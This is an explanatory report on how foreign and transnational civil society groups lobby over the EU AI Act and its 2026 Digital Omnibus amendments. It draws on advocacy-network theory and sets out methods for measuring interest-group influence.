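# How transnational civil society coalitions influence AI rules outside their home jurisdiction

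## What are these coalitions, and which AI rules do they try to change?

Transnational civil society coalitions are alliances of civil society organisations (CSOs, also called NGOs) from several countries that campaign together to change a law or policy. CSOs are non-profit groups, such as rights groups, consumer associations and advocacy institutes, that work independently of governments and companies. Coalitions working on AI policy direct much of their effort at the European Union, which adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act is the first comprehensive law on AI, and it binds companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based. Most leading AI developers are American, and the US Congress has passed no comparable law, so American groups have a reason to lobby in Brussels as well as in Washington.

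In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) asked EU lawmakers, in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, to make the AI Act cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Lawmakers were still debating whether to do so. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had drafted the Act in 2021 around specific uses of AI, and its draft effectively exempted developers whose models had no particular use. Most of the group worked at US institutions: the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and Yale. They had American products in mind, including ChatGPT, DALL-E 2 and Google's Bard. They wanted developers to have duties from data collection onwards. They also objected to a clause in the version EU governments favoured, which let developers avoid responsibility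 by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 further signatories, some of them European, such as the German group AlgorithmWatch.

The final Act does put duties on developers of general-purpose models, as the brief had urged. This is weak evidence of influence, because EU governments had already proposed some such duties before the brief appeared, and members of the European Parliament were reportedly considering their own.

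Gebru and colleagues expected the Act to "set the regulatory tone" worldwide, as the EU's data protection law had done before it. A campaign built on that expectation depends on two steps:

1. A group from outside the EU changes what an EU rule requires.
2. That rule then changes what developers or governments outside the EU do.

Either step can happen without the other. A US group might win a clause in an EU rule that companies then apply only to their European customers, or an EU rule might spread around the world without any foreign group having shaped it. Evidence of one step is therefore not evidence of the other. A group whose real aim is change at home needs both steps to succeed. For illustration, if it has a one in four chance of changing the rule, and the changed rule has a one in three chance of altering conduct in the US, the whole campaign has a one in twelve chance of success.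 A group that cares about people in the EU for their own sake can count the new rule as a success by itself.

In April 2026, ten US groups, including Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, asked the EU to resist pressure from the Trump administration to weaken its digital laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington also signed the joint letter, *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* (EPIC, 2026). The groups hoped EU rules would spread, and wrote that US groups had for many years pointed to the EU as a model for federal privacy and digital law. They also feared that weaker EU laws would embolden American companies and officials to push for deregulation elsewhere.

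### Which groups are foreign?

A foreign group is a civil society organization whose seat, main funding or leadership lies outside the jurisdiction whose rules it tries to change. The groups most active on the AI Act are often foreign by one of these criteria but not by another.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on catastrophic risks from advanced technology, comes closest to a clear case of a group trying to influence AI rules outside its home jurisdiction. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), gives an address in Campbell, California, and lists it as a US charity. FLI's *Finances* page reports that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI takes no money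 from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Its policy lead, however, is a European, Mark Brakel. He once advised the Dutch government, and the organisers of a Singapore conference on AI list him under the Netherlands in SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025).

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit founded in 1994, has a European arm in Brussels. In 2026, the MacArthur Foundation awarded the parent organization $900,000 over three years. CDT Europe is registered separately under Belgian law, has its own board, and refuses donations from private companies, according to its *Europe Office* page. In 2022, its funders were a mix of American and European foundations. Despite its separate registration, CDT Europe (2025) described itself in a one-page profile as part of "CDT Global".

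Access Now, a digital rights group, has legal entities in the United States, Belgium, Tunisia and Costa Rica. It is a tax-exempt charity under US law but refuses US government money, as *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability* explains. The receipts dated 2025 on its *Funding* page total about $15.7 million. Five EU governments (Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and Finland) supplied about $6.7 million of that, or more than two-fifths. Access Now passes some of this money on to other groups, but the large Swedish contribution still makes it hard to describe Access Now as an American lobby.

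When Britain left the EU in January 2020, ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, and Amnesty International became foreign by seat because both have their headquarters in London. ARTICLE 19 is a British charity. Governments and other institutional donors provided 57% of its funds in 2023–24, and its *Our funding* page lists the European Commission and the US State Department among its donors. It has had a foundation in the Netherlands since 1986, but the foundation's board members are employees of the British charity, and ARTICLE 19 reported a year in which the foundation carried out no activities. Its working link to the EU is a senior advocacy officer who joined in April 2023 and works from Brussels. Amnesty's International Secretariat is a British company with its address at Easton Street, London (Amnesty International, 2023). Amnesty also runs a lobbying office in Brussels, which coordinates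 with national Amnesty organisations across Europe and, according to Amnesty International's *About our office*, takes no government money for advocacy. Those national organisations lobby their own governments, so much of Amnesty's work on EU law is ordinary domestic politics.

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is based in Europe but has American members and funders. It is a Brussels association under Belgian law, with more than 50 NGOs in its network. Members must be legal entities active in a European state, and each has a vote in the general assembly. EDRi's *Our Network* page lists EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group in San Francisco, as members. Access Now and ARTICLE 19 are also members, and Amnesty is an observer. EDRi's *Funding* page for 2025 lists the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations alongside Dutch and German ones, but it gives no amounts,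 so it doesn't show whether American or European foundations gave more.

### What the AI Act requires

These groups have lobbied over nearly every part of the Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and most systems fall into the lowest, where it adds few or no duties. The parts that matter here are these:

- **Prohibited practices.** The Act bans nine uses outright. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and live facial recognition by police in public places. The police ban has exceptions.
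- **High-risk systems.** These are systems in fields that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, or safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.
- **Transparency duties.** People must learn when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Companies whose systems generate images, sound or text must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
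- **General-purpose AI models.** These have a chapter of their own, outside the risk levels. A provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The most powerful models carry further duties, including safety evaluations and the reporting of serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

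Article 2 of the EU AI Act sets out who has to comply. It covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. A Californian firm that screens job applicants for a Spanish employer therefore falls under the Act even if all its servers and employees are in California.

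The maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide annual turnover. It is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could thus be fined up to €7 billion for a prohibited practice and €3 billion for breaking the rules on models. Smaller firms have lower caps.

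### How an EU law is made, and how this one changed

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, whose members are elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each works out its own version. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in a meeting called a trilogue, and settle on one text, which both bodies must formally approve. The AI Act took more than three years, from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force on 1 August 2024.

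The law that amended the AI Act took about eight months. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. The Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026. On 16 June it replaced them with a text it had agreed with the Council, and that text corresponds to the final act (European Parliament, 2026). Adoption followed on 29 June, according to the law firm Cooley, and the EU published the law on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Outsiders had much less time to be heard, though rights groups did campaign against the change (EDRi, 2026). Cooley notes that the Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals, such as dropping the duty to register systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk.

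The Omnibus left the structure of the Act in place and moved its dates. Cooley and a second law firm, in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), give the same new deadlines for high-risk systems:

| Rules | Original start | Start as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
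| Chatbot and deepfake disclosure | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ninth ban: AI-made sexual images without consent, and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed fields (hiring, education, policing) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

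In December 2026, the duties on developers of large models are in force and the Commission can enforce them, but the rules for high-risk systems, the core part of the Act that rights groups cared about most, do not yet apply. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator in Brussels, sole charge of systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, though national authorities keep the lead in some sectors, including policing and finance.

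The EU's AI Act left many details to be settled after Parliament voted on it. The Commission writes guidelines on what the Act's terms mean, as it has done for the prohibited practices. Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. European standards bodies write the technical standards for high-risk systems, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Each of these texts can tighten or loosen a duty, and advocates can lobby over each one, usually with less press attention than during the passage of the Act.

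### Legal reach and voluntary spread

When the EU's powers to enforce its rules on AI models took effect, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. Whether that is true outside Europe depends on which of three things "top regulator" means.

A law applies extraterritorially when it directly binds people or companies outside the territory of the body that made it, as the EU's AI Act does under Article 2. The de facto Brussels Effect occurs when companies apply EU rules to products or users outside the EU although no law there requires it. The de jure Brussels Effect occurs when governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on EU law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term and set out the market conditions under which she expects the effect.

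An American company that sells hiring software in Paris must meet the EU AI Act's rules for that product, once they apply, because EU law binds it directly. If the company then ships the same tested and documented version to employers in Ohio, that is the de facto effect. If Ohio's legislature passes a hiring law that copies the EU's rules, that is the de jure effect. A lawyer can establish the direct legal duty by reading Article 2. Establishing the other two requires evidence of what the company ships in Ohio, what it would have shipped anyway, and where the legislators got their text.

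Most of that evidence so far concerns an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It governs how organisations collect, use and share personal data, gives people rights such as access to their data and its deletion, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Like the AI Act, it reaches beyond the EU's borders, to companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. American privacy groups took part in the fight over its text, and companies and governments on several continents have since had years to copy it or ignore it, far longer than they have had with the AI Act. A developer can also satisfy Article 2 of the AI Act without spreading its rules, by keeping a product out of the EU.

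## How do advocacy networks change rules abroad, and how can their influence be measured?

The best-known theory of cross-border campaigns, from Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), predates lobbying over AI. It concerns transnational advocacy networks, meaning activists and organisations in several countries who share values, exchange information and campaign together. The book's cases were human rights in Latin America, the environment, and violence against women. Applying its conclusions to AI is an extrapolation, but it yields predictions that can be tested against evidence on the AI Act.

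### The boomerang

Keck and Sikkink called their central pattern the boomerang. Groups that cannot move their own government ask allies abroad to bring outside pressure on it, so that advocacy travels, as E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* puts it, in a "local-international-local pattern". It has four steps:

1. A group asks its government to stop an abuse, and the government ignores, silences or persecutes it.
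2. The group sends what it knows to organisations abroad that share its aims.
3. Those organisations persuade their own governments, or an international body, to take up the case.
4. The foreign governments or the international body press the first government, for example by withholding aid or shaming it in public.

Argentina is one of Keck and Sikkink's main cases. After a military coup in 1976, the junta secretly abducted and killed thousands of people, and the courts did not help their relatives. Argentine groups and exiles passed testimony abroad. Amnesty International sent a mission and published its findings, and the United States cut military aid. In 1978 the junta agreed to admit investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, and Washington released export credits it had withheld. Disappearances fell steeply around that time. Keck and Sikkink attributed much of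 the decline to outside pressure, but they had to answer the rival explanation that the junta had already destroyed the armed groups it was fighting.

They sorted networks' tactics into four kinds. Information politics means getting credible facts quickly to people who can use them, as the Argentine groups did with testimony. Symbolic politics means finding an event or image that makes a distant problem vivid. For example, *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) recounts how a human-shaped robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square at the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Leverage politics means calling on someone more powerful than the campaigners, such as a government that controls aid. Accountability politics means holding officials to their promises. A foreign group in Brussels has no votes to offer, so it has little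 leverage of its own and must rely on European lawmakers or governments. It can use accountability politics freely, because the EU has a Charter of Fundamental Rights and has repeatedly promised trustworthy AI.

Keck and Sikkink divide influence into five stages. Campaigners first get an issue onto the agenda, then change what governments say about it, then change procedures, for instance by winning a seat at hearings. After that they may change policy, and finally behaviour. Each stage counts as influence, and a campaign can stall at any of them. A Brussels group has reached the second stage when a Commissioner uses its phrase in a speech, and the fourth when it gets a clause into the AI Act. It reaches the fifth if a Californian company tests its models differently because of that clause. Most of the disagreement about the EU's reach concerns whether campaigns get to this last stage.

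Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns are more likely to succeed when the issue involves bodily harm to vulnerable people and campaigners can briefly explain who caused it. Dense networks, with many members who often exchange reliable information, also improve the odds. The target has to be open to leverage, either because it needs something from outsiders or because it cares about its reputation and has made promises it isn't keeping.

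The first of these conditions favours campaigns against particular uses of AI. When police arrest a man after a false face match, the victim and the force responsible are both easy to identify. A model that might one day help someone make a biological weapon has no victims yet, and several people's choices would lie between the developer and any harm. If Keck and Sikkink are right, rights groups that wanted bans on police and workplace uses should have done better in Brussels than groups worried about future catastrophes. The Digital Omnibus's ban on AI-made sexual images without consent fits their account, but it is a single case chosen after the event.

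### Where lobbying in Brussels departs from the boomerang

An American group that lobbies the EU over AI starts in roughly the same position as a boomerang campaign, with a home government that won't act, although a Congress that passes no law is a much milder obstacle than a junta. After that the two have little in common. A boomerang campaign asks foreign allies to press the home government, whereas the American group asks the EU for a rule that binds American companies directly, which doesn't require the US government's agreement.

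This changes who applies the pressure. In Argentina's case, the pressure depended on foreign officials continuing to care about people in another country, and it could lapse when they lost interest. The EU enforces the AI Act to protect people in the EU, backed by the threat of a fine or the loss of a large market. Step four of the boomerang is therefore much more reliable in Brussels. However, an American campaigner who works through Brussels may win a rule that does nothing for Americans, whereas Argentines felt the effects when the junta gave way.

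The balance of power is also different. The United States was far stronger than Argentina, so American pressure hurt. When US groups try to influence American companies through Brussels, their own government is the one best placed to push back against the EU, which is why the April 2026 letter from US groups asked the EU to stand firm. Keck and Sikkink's model does not include the home government pressuring the foreign one.

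Christopher Pallas's variant of the model comes a little closer to the Brussels case. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that international NGOs start when they meet an obstacle at the international level, so that advocacy runs from international to local and back. As in Brussels, professional organisations begin the campaign without a request from local victims. But the NGOs in Pallas's variant look for local partners to help them clear an international blockage, whereas an American group in Brussels looks for a legislature to influence.

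Political scientists have an older name for that search, venue shopping, which means taking a cause to the institution most likely to support it. It describes the Future of Life Institute (FLI) better than the boomerang does. FLI works on catastrophes that would cross borders, so a law in any jurisdiction would serve its purpose if it bound the leading developers. If groups choose Brussels as a venue, their effort there should rise when Washington is closed to them and fall when Congress or a large state such as California offers something comparable. A group concerned only with Europeans would have no reason to shift its effort in response to US politics.

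### From promise to conduct

Keck and Sikkink said less about what happens after a government gives in. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink addressed this in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999) with their spiral model, in which a government under pressure moves through five phases. It starts with repression, and when a network exposes the abuse, the government denies it or denies that foreigners have any right to judge. As pressure grows, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing a few well-known prisoners. Later it grants the norm "prescriptive status", meaning it ratifies treaties, writes the norm into law and stops disputing it. In the last phase it follows the norm in practice. The spiral is a series of boomerangs, each of which gives domestic groups a little more room to act, and a government can get stuck or slide back at any point.

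In the tactical concession phase, officials usually think their concessions commit them to little, but critics then quote those concessions back at them. A government that has signed a treaty to quiet its critics finds it harder to say afterwards that the subject is none of its critics' business.

Risse, Ropp and Sikkink (2013), in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, revised the model and extended it to great powers, corporations and guerrilla groups. They focused mainly on the gap between commitment and compliance. *The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance*, a paper on the updated model, defines commitment as accepting a norm, which an actor can do without acting on it. The University of Oslo's *HR* lecture slides list four things that move an actor from commitment to compliance: coercion, changed incentives, persuasion, and help with building the capacity to comply.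 They also list five conditions that affect how likely this move is: whether the state is democratic, whether it can control its own territory, whether one central body or many scattered ones implement the rule, how much the actor depends on outsiders for money or trade (material vulnerability), and how much it minds losing their good opinion (social vulnerability).

Several of these conditions also apply to AI companies. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has made a commitment, but it may be only a tactical concession. Developers with large European sales and a reputation to protect should be the most likely to go further and change what they do outside Europe too. A company with few European customers and an owner who enjoys fighting regulators is likely to stop at signing, or not sign at all. The condition about implementation suggests that the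 duties on general-purpose models should change conduct sooner and more evenly than those on high-risk systems, because the AI Office supervises the models centrally, while national authorities will share much of the work on high-risk systems. The postponement of the high-risk duties makes that comparison harder for now.

The model gives reason to expect governments to pass AI laws that look European on paper but change little. Copying a statute commits a government to its rules, but enforcing them takes inspectors, courts and money. Counting the countries with laws resembling the AI Act therefore measures only commitment, and the gap between commitment and compliance should be widest where the state is weakest.

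All this stretches a model built to explain how governments stopped torturing and killing people. A developer that resists documentation duties isn't in a phase of repression, and unlike a state, it can leave a market.

### Which causes get taken up

There are many more grievances than campaigns. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, attributed this to a few central organisations that act as gatekeepers. In disarmament they were the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Once one of them committed money and staff to an issue, smaller groups followed, and if they stayed away the issue tended to fade. Clifford Bob had found something similar in human rights. Unlike most of this literature, Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) examines issues that campaigners declined as well as those they adopted. Researchers who study only successful campaigns can't tell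 which features of those campaigns mattered.

The killer robots campaign also puzzled Carpenter. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she asked why humanitarian groups targeted weapons that did not yet exist instead of depleted uranium munitions, or drones, which the public already cared about. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen went further, arguing that the campaign lacked nearly everything theorists thought a campaign needed. The weapons had not hurt anyone, and the case for a ban was hard to state briefly. No government sponsored the campaign, whereas Canada had fronted the one on landmines and Norway had supported the one on cluster munitions. Some respected figures in the field thought robots might even reduce civilian deaths by removing human error. Two other global weapons campaigns were already competing for the same staff and money.

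Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen base their explanation on the careers of campaigners. They compared six disarmament campaigns, using links between websites, interviews and the published work histories of staff, and found that much the same organisations and a small group of professionals kept reappearing. People took their expertise and contacts with them when they moved between groups. A new campaign is cheaper to launch with old partners, and specialists look for the next issue that suits what they know. On this view, the start of a campaign depends more on whether staff have time free, or several groups are racing to be first on a subject, than on whether political conditions are favourable. The two researchers also describe "campaign pathologies", in which that race produces campaigns with too little money or political support to succeed.

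They present this as a qualification of Carpenter's theory, and it is a substantial one. Large NGOs have less control over the agenda than she thought, because the people who shape it move around. E-International Relations' *Review* of *"Lost" Causes* makes a related criticism, that Carpenter leaves the gatekeepers' own interests largely unexamined. It also notes her concession that a trigger event can sometimes put an issue on the agenda without the usual conditions. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, nineteen months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, is an obvious candidate for such an event.

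For AI, the two accounts predict different patterns. If gatekeepers decide which issues advance, an issue should have progressed in Brussels once central bodies such as EDRi or Access Now adopted it, and stalled without them. If careers and old partnerships matter more, the coalition on the AI Act should resemble the earlier one on data protection, with many of the same people making arguments about fundamental rights, and new organisations should have raised the worries about catastrophic risk. There is some support for the second pattern. Fenner, in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, analysed the policy and campaign documents of civil society groups in Brussels and found them split between established digital rights groups and newer ones focused on AI and existential risk. Fenner attributes the difference to the groups' institutional setting, organisation and funding. The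 second camp's emergence and its access to policy debates are some evidence against a strong version of the gatekeeping account, though that account could still hold if the new groups' funders acted as gatekeepers.

### Information in exchange for access

*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), by Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, argues that NGOs gain influence by giving officials information they lack about technology, conditions on the ground or what the public will accept. In return, officials give access to the groups that supply useful information, and those groups get more of what they want. The study surveyed more than 400 NGOs involved in five international organisations and interviewed officials. Its evidence favoured this explanation over three others, in which influence comes from money, networks or mobilising the public. However, much of the evidence consists of NGOs'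 own reports of their influence, and groups that spend their time supplying information to officials may be inclined to believe that it works.

Rule-making has since changed in ways that suit such groups. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* that advocates increasingly help to write rules instead of lobbying governments to do so. In human rights, many have turned from diplomats at the UN to its independent expert committees. This work is quiet and depends on personal trust, and successful campaigners often knew the committee members before those members were elected.

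The AI Act's Code of Practice, guidelines and technical standards are written in that sort of setting. If Tallberg and colleagues are right, foreign groups with technical staff, even those unknown to the public, should have had more effect on these texts than on the Act's headline bans. Money should matter mainly because it pays for expertise. Groups that relied on petitions should have done best in the parliamentary phase, when salience (the public and media attention an issue receives while officials decide it) was high.

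Joshua Busby's *Moral Movements and Foreign Policy* (2010) draws on hundreds of interviews with policy practitioners to ask when governments accept a costly demand on moral grounds. He found that it depends on domestic gatekeepers, the officials who can block a policy (Carpenter's gatekeepers are NGOs). When values and costs conflict, values win if those officials consider them important enough. In the EU, the ministers of large member states hold that position. Campaigns should therefore have fared worst where a rule threatened something a large government wanted for itself, such as police powers or a national AI champion. A foreign group with no voters in that country would have been poorly placed to change the minister's mind.

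### Measuring influence

Claiming that a group influenced an EU rule means comparing that rule with the one the EU would have adopted without the group's involvement, which nobody can observe. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Andreas Dür, 2008) compares three ways of measuring influence and recommends combining them because each has weaknesses.

The simplest way to measure influence is a reputation survey, in which researchers ask officials, lawmakers and lobbyists to rate how influential each group was, then average the answers. This is useful for studying trilogues because participants know about phone calls and private conversations that left no written record. But respondents tend to remember the groups they saw often or read about in the press, and some have reasons to misstate a group's influence. A lawmaker may prefer to say that an idea was her own. A company that wants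 a rule repealed may attribute it to foreign activists, while activists who are foreign may want to understate their role.

Preference attainment asks how close the final rule came to what a group wanted. Researchers place the possible outcomes on a scale, usually from the group's public statements and the successive drafts of the law, and calculate:

A = 1 − |x − p| / D

Here p is the outcome the group asked for, x is the actual outcome, and D is the largest possible distance on the scale. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. A is 1 if the group got exactly what it asked for and 0 if the result was as far from that as possible. For a group with several demands, researchers average the scores, sometimes giving more weight to the important demands.

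Take an invented case. A law on testing AI models could fall anywhere from 0 (no duties) to 100 (independent tests of every model before release). An American group asks for 100, and the law ends up at 80. The group's score is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8, so it got 80 per cent of what it wanted, and its annual report describes a triumph. But the government of a large member state had wanted a law at about 80 all along, for reasons to do with its own industry, and had the votes to get it. Suppose the law would have landed at 76 without the American group. Then the group's influence is the difference between the two scores:

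0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04

The first group caused 4 of the 80 points, a twentieth of its apparent success. Suppose a second group also asks for 100, on a different law, and ends up with 30. Its preference attainment score is 0.3. If that law would have stood at 5 without the group's work, its influence was 0.25, about six times the first group's. Ranking the two by preference attainment would put them in the wrong order.

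In a real case, nobody knows the values that the invented example sets at 76 and 5, and refining the formula doesn't reveal them. Preference attainment is still worth calculating because researchers can do it for hundreds of groups at once, and a group that got nothing it asked for has a hard time claiming influence unless it stopped something worse.

*What Survives Legalisation?*, David Lake's 2026 master's thesis at Leiden University, matches demands to outcomes on the AI Act. Lake grouped the submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation by the beliefs expressed in them and compared these with the law of 2024. Beliefs about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were more visible in the final text than broad claims about values or strategy. Lake suggests that this is because EU law has to consist of enforceable duties, so drafters keep what they can turn into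 such duties and drop the rest. He rightly disclaims any causal account of who influenced whom, because under such a filter a group that asks for technical documentation will score higher than one that asks for democratic control over AI, even if neither persuaded anybody.

### Tracing the cause

The third method, process tracing, reconstructs a decision step by step from documents and interviews to test whether one event caused another. Researchers ask what they would expect to find if the group's lobbying had produced the clause, and what they would expect if it hadn't. Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, gave the resulting tests names that are still used. The examples here are invented.

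| Test | Evidence about a clause | If researchers find it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The group sent in its text before the clause first appeared in a draft | The claim survives, with a little more support | The claim all but fails |
| Smoking gun | In a dated email, a negotiator credits the group's text | Strong support | The claim weakens slightly |
| Straw in the wind | The group met the lawmaker who proposed the clause | Slight support | The claim weakens slightly |
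| Doubly decisive | In a complete record of the talks, the clause has no other source | The claim is as good as proved | The claim is as good as refuted |

The strength of a test depends on the ratio between the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. Under Bayes' rule, you multiply your prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose you start with a 20 per cent chance that the group caused the clause, which is odds of 0.25, and then learn that it sent its text in time. You think the chance of this was 95 per cent if the group caused the clause and 50 per cent if it didn't, since plenty of groups send in texts early. The ratio is 1.9, which raises the odds to about 0.48 and the probability to 32 per cent. If the text had arrived too late, the ratio would have been 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the probability would have fallen to about 2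 per cent.

Next you find the email. Perhaps 40 per cent of real cases leave one behind, and so do 5 per cent of false ones, because negotiators sometimes send such emails out of politeness. The email is therefore 8 times as likely if the influence was real, which raises the probability from 32 to about 79 per cent. If you had searched and found nothing, the probability would have fallen only to about 23 per cent, since most real influence leaves no such email. (The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.) All these numbers are made up, and researchers seldom have better ones. The exercise is useful because it forces them to estimate how often they would see the same evidence if the group had made no difference.

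Most published claims about lobbying rest on straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as when a group held meetings and ran a campaign and the law then changed in its favor. Smoking-gun evidence is rare in Brussels because the decisive talks are private, and Hall and colleagues warn that advocacy through personal relationships in informal settings is hard to study. Finding no trace of influence is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. Hoop tests, which a claim must pass to remain plausible, are often the most practical because drafts and submissions carry dates. The claim that the April 2023 brief from Gebru and colleagues influenced EU rules does badly on such a test, because EU governments had acted before the brief appeared. The narrower claim that it influenced a particular duty, one that no earlier draft contained, might still pass.

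### Where the measurements go wrong

Foreign groups rarely work alone, so their share of a victory is hard to isolate. Suppose that an American and a German group both lobby for a clause, that either one would have been enough to secure it, and that with neither the law would have been 30 points weaker. Removing either group alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero by the calculation used above, but together they have an influence of 30 points. A funder deciding whether to pay for the American group needs its individual figure, while a historian explaining the law needs the joint one. Many arguments about who deserves credit for a rule come from confusing the two. The most helpful evidence would come from demands that the foreign group made and its European partners did not, because the partners can't explain those results.

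Groups also choose which position to state. In the invented testing law, the American group could have privately wanted 100 but asked for 80 because it thought 80 was realistic, and it would then have scored a perfect 1. Another group might ask for 100 while being content with 60, get 60, and score 0.6 despite having everything it wanted. Hall and colleagues observe that NGOs tend to moderate their demands as they become more professional, which would raise their scores without giving them more power. When researchers can get internal documents or early drafts of position papers, comparing them with the public version helps. Starting the scale from the Commission's proposal also helps, because a group then gets no credit for what the text already contained.

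Advocacy groups have good reason to tell their donors that they won. Some of these claims are true, but annual reports are a poor source for the size of an effect. They are more useful for dates, meetings and texts, which researchers can check against the institutions' own records. A claim deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when an industry lobbyist admits that a rival group changed a particular article, or a campaigner says that a clause would have passed anyway.

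A group's score also depends on when researchers measure it. A group that scored 0.8 when the EU adopted the AI Act may score less now, because the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties in fields such as hiring and policing by sixteen months. If you value those duties over the ten years from their original start date, the delay alone removes about 13 per cent of their value, assuming the EU doesn't postpone them again. Guidelines and technical standards can weaken the duties further without any change to the law, and weak enforcement can remove nearly all of their value. Later decisions can also add to a group's gains. To measure what a campaign achieved, researchers need to score it at the proposal, at adoption, after each amendment, and again once companies have had to comply.

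## How do groups from outside the EU get a say in its AI rules, and should they?

American and Kenyan groups have no vote in EU elections and no minister in the Council, but EU institutions hear from outsiders at every stage of a law, from the first questionnaire to the guidance that officials write after adoption. Korkea-aho (2016) argues in *‘Mr Smith Goes To Brussels’* that the EU makes lobbying by outsiders easy because it relies on openness to outside interests to justify its law-making. Many of the lobbyists in that study are companies and governments with a stake in chemicals or aviation. Groups that work on AI use the same channels, usually with less money.

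### Consultations

Before the Commission proposes a major law, it usually posts an online questionnaire that anyone in the world can answer. Replying is free but takes staff time. The Commission has no duty to act on the replies.

Rasmussen and Alexandrova (2012), in *Foreign Interests Lobbying Brussels*, studied who used this channel from outside the EU between 2001 and 2010. Most of the foreign participants came from North America, but the differences between regions disappeared once the analysis controlled for the factors that lead a country's groups to take part. Participation was higher from countries that were richer, more democratic or traded more with the EU. A country's economic and political structure also helped to explain which kinds of organisation represented it.

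There was little sign that Americans had an advantage simply for being American. The outcome was still lopsided, because poor countries that sell little to Europe hardly appear in the record, even if EU rules affect their people. The study counts replies but does not show whether any of them changed a draft, and it ends a decade before the Commission first consulted the public on an AI law.

Foreign participants are also hard to count because official records classify organisations by address. Korkea-aho points out that a search of the EU's lobby register for non-EU organisations misses the American Chamber of Commerce, which represents US business in Brussels, because it has an office in Belgium. The same search would miss CDT Europe, which is registered in Belgium.

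The Commission's broadest consultation on AI ran from 20 February to 14 June 2020. It concerned a White Paper that set out options for what became the AI Act. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) uses the replies to compare what companies and other organisations wanted. It starts with 1,216 contributions and excludes 460 that didn't identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. About 40 per cent of the remaining 505 came from businesses and their associations.

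The questionnaire asked respondents to rate six worries about AI, such as discrimination or danger to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). It asked them to rate six possible legal requirements in the same way, including human oversight and record-keeping. The researchers averaged each set of six answers and estimated the typical score for each type of organisation:

| Type of organisation | Worry about AI | Support for strict requirements |
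|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Trade unions, public authorities and others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

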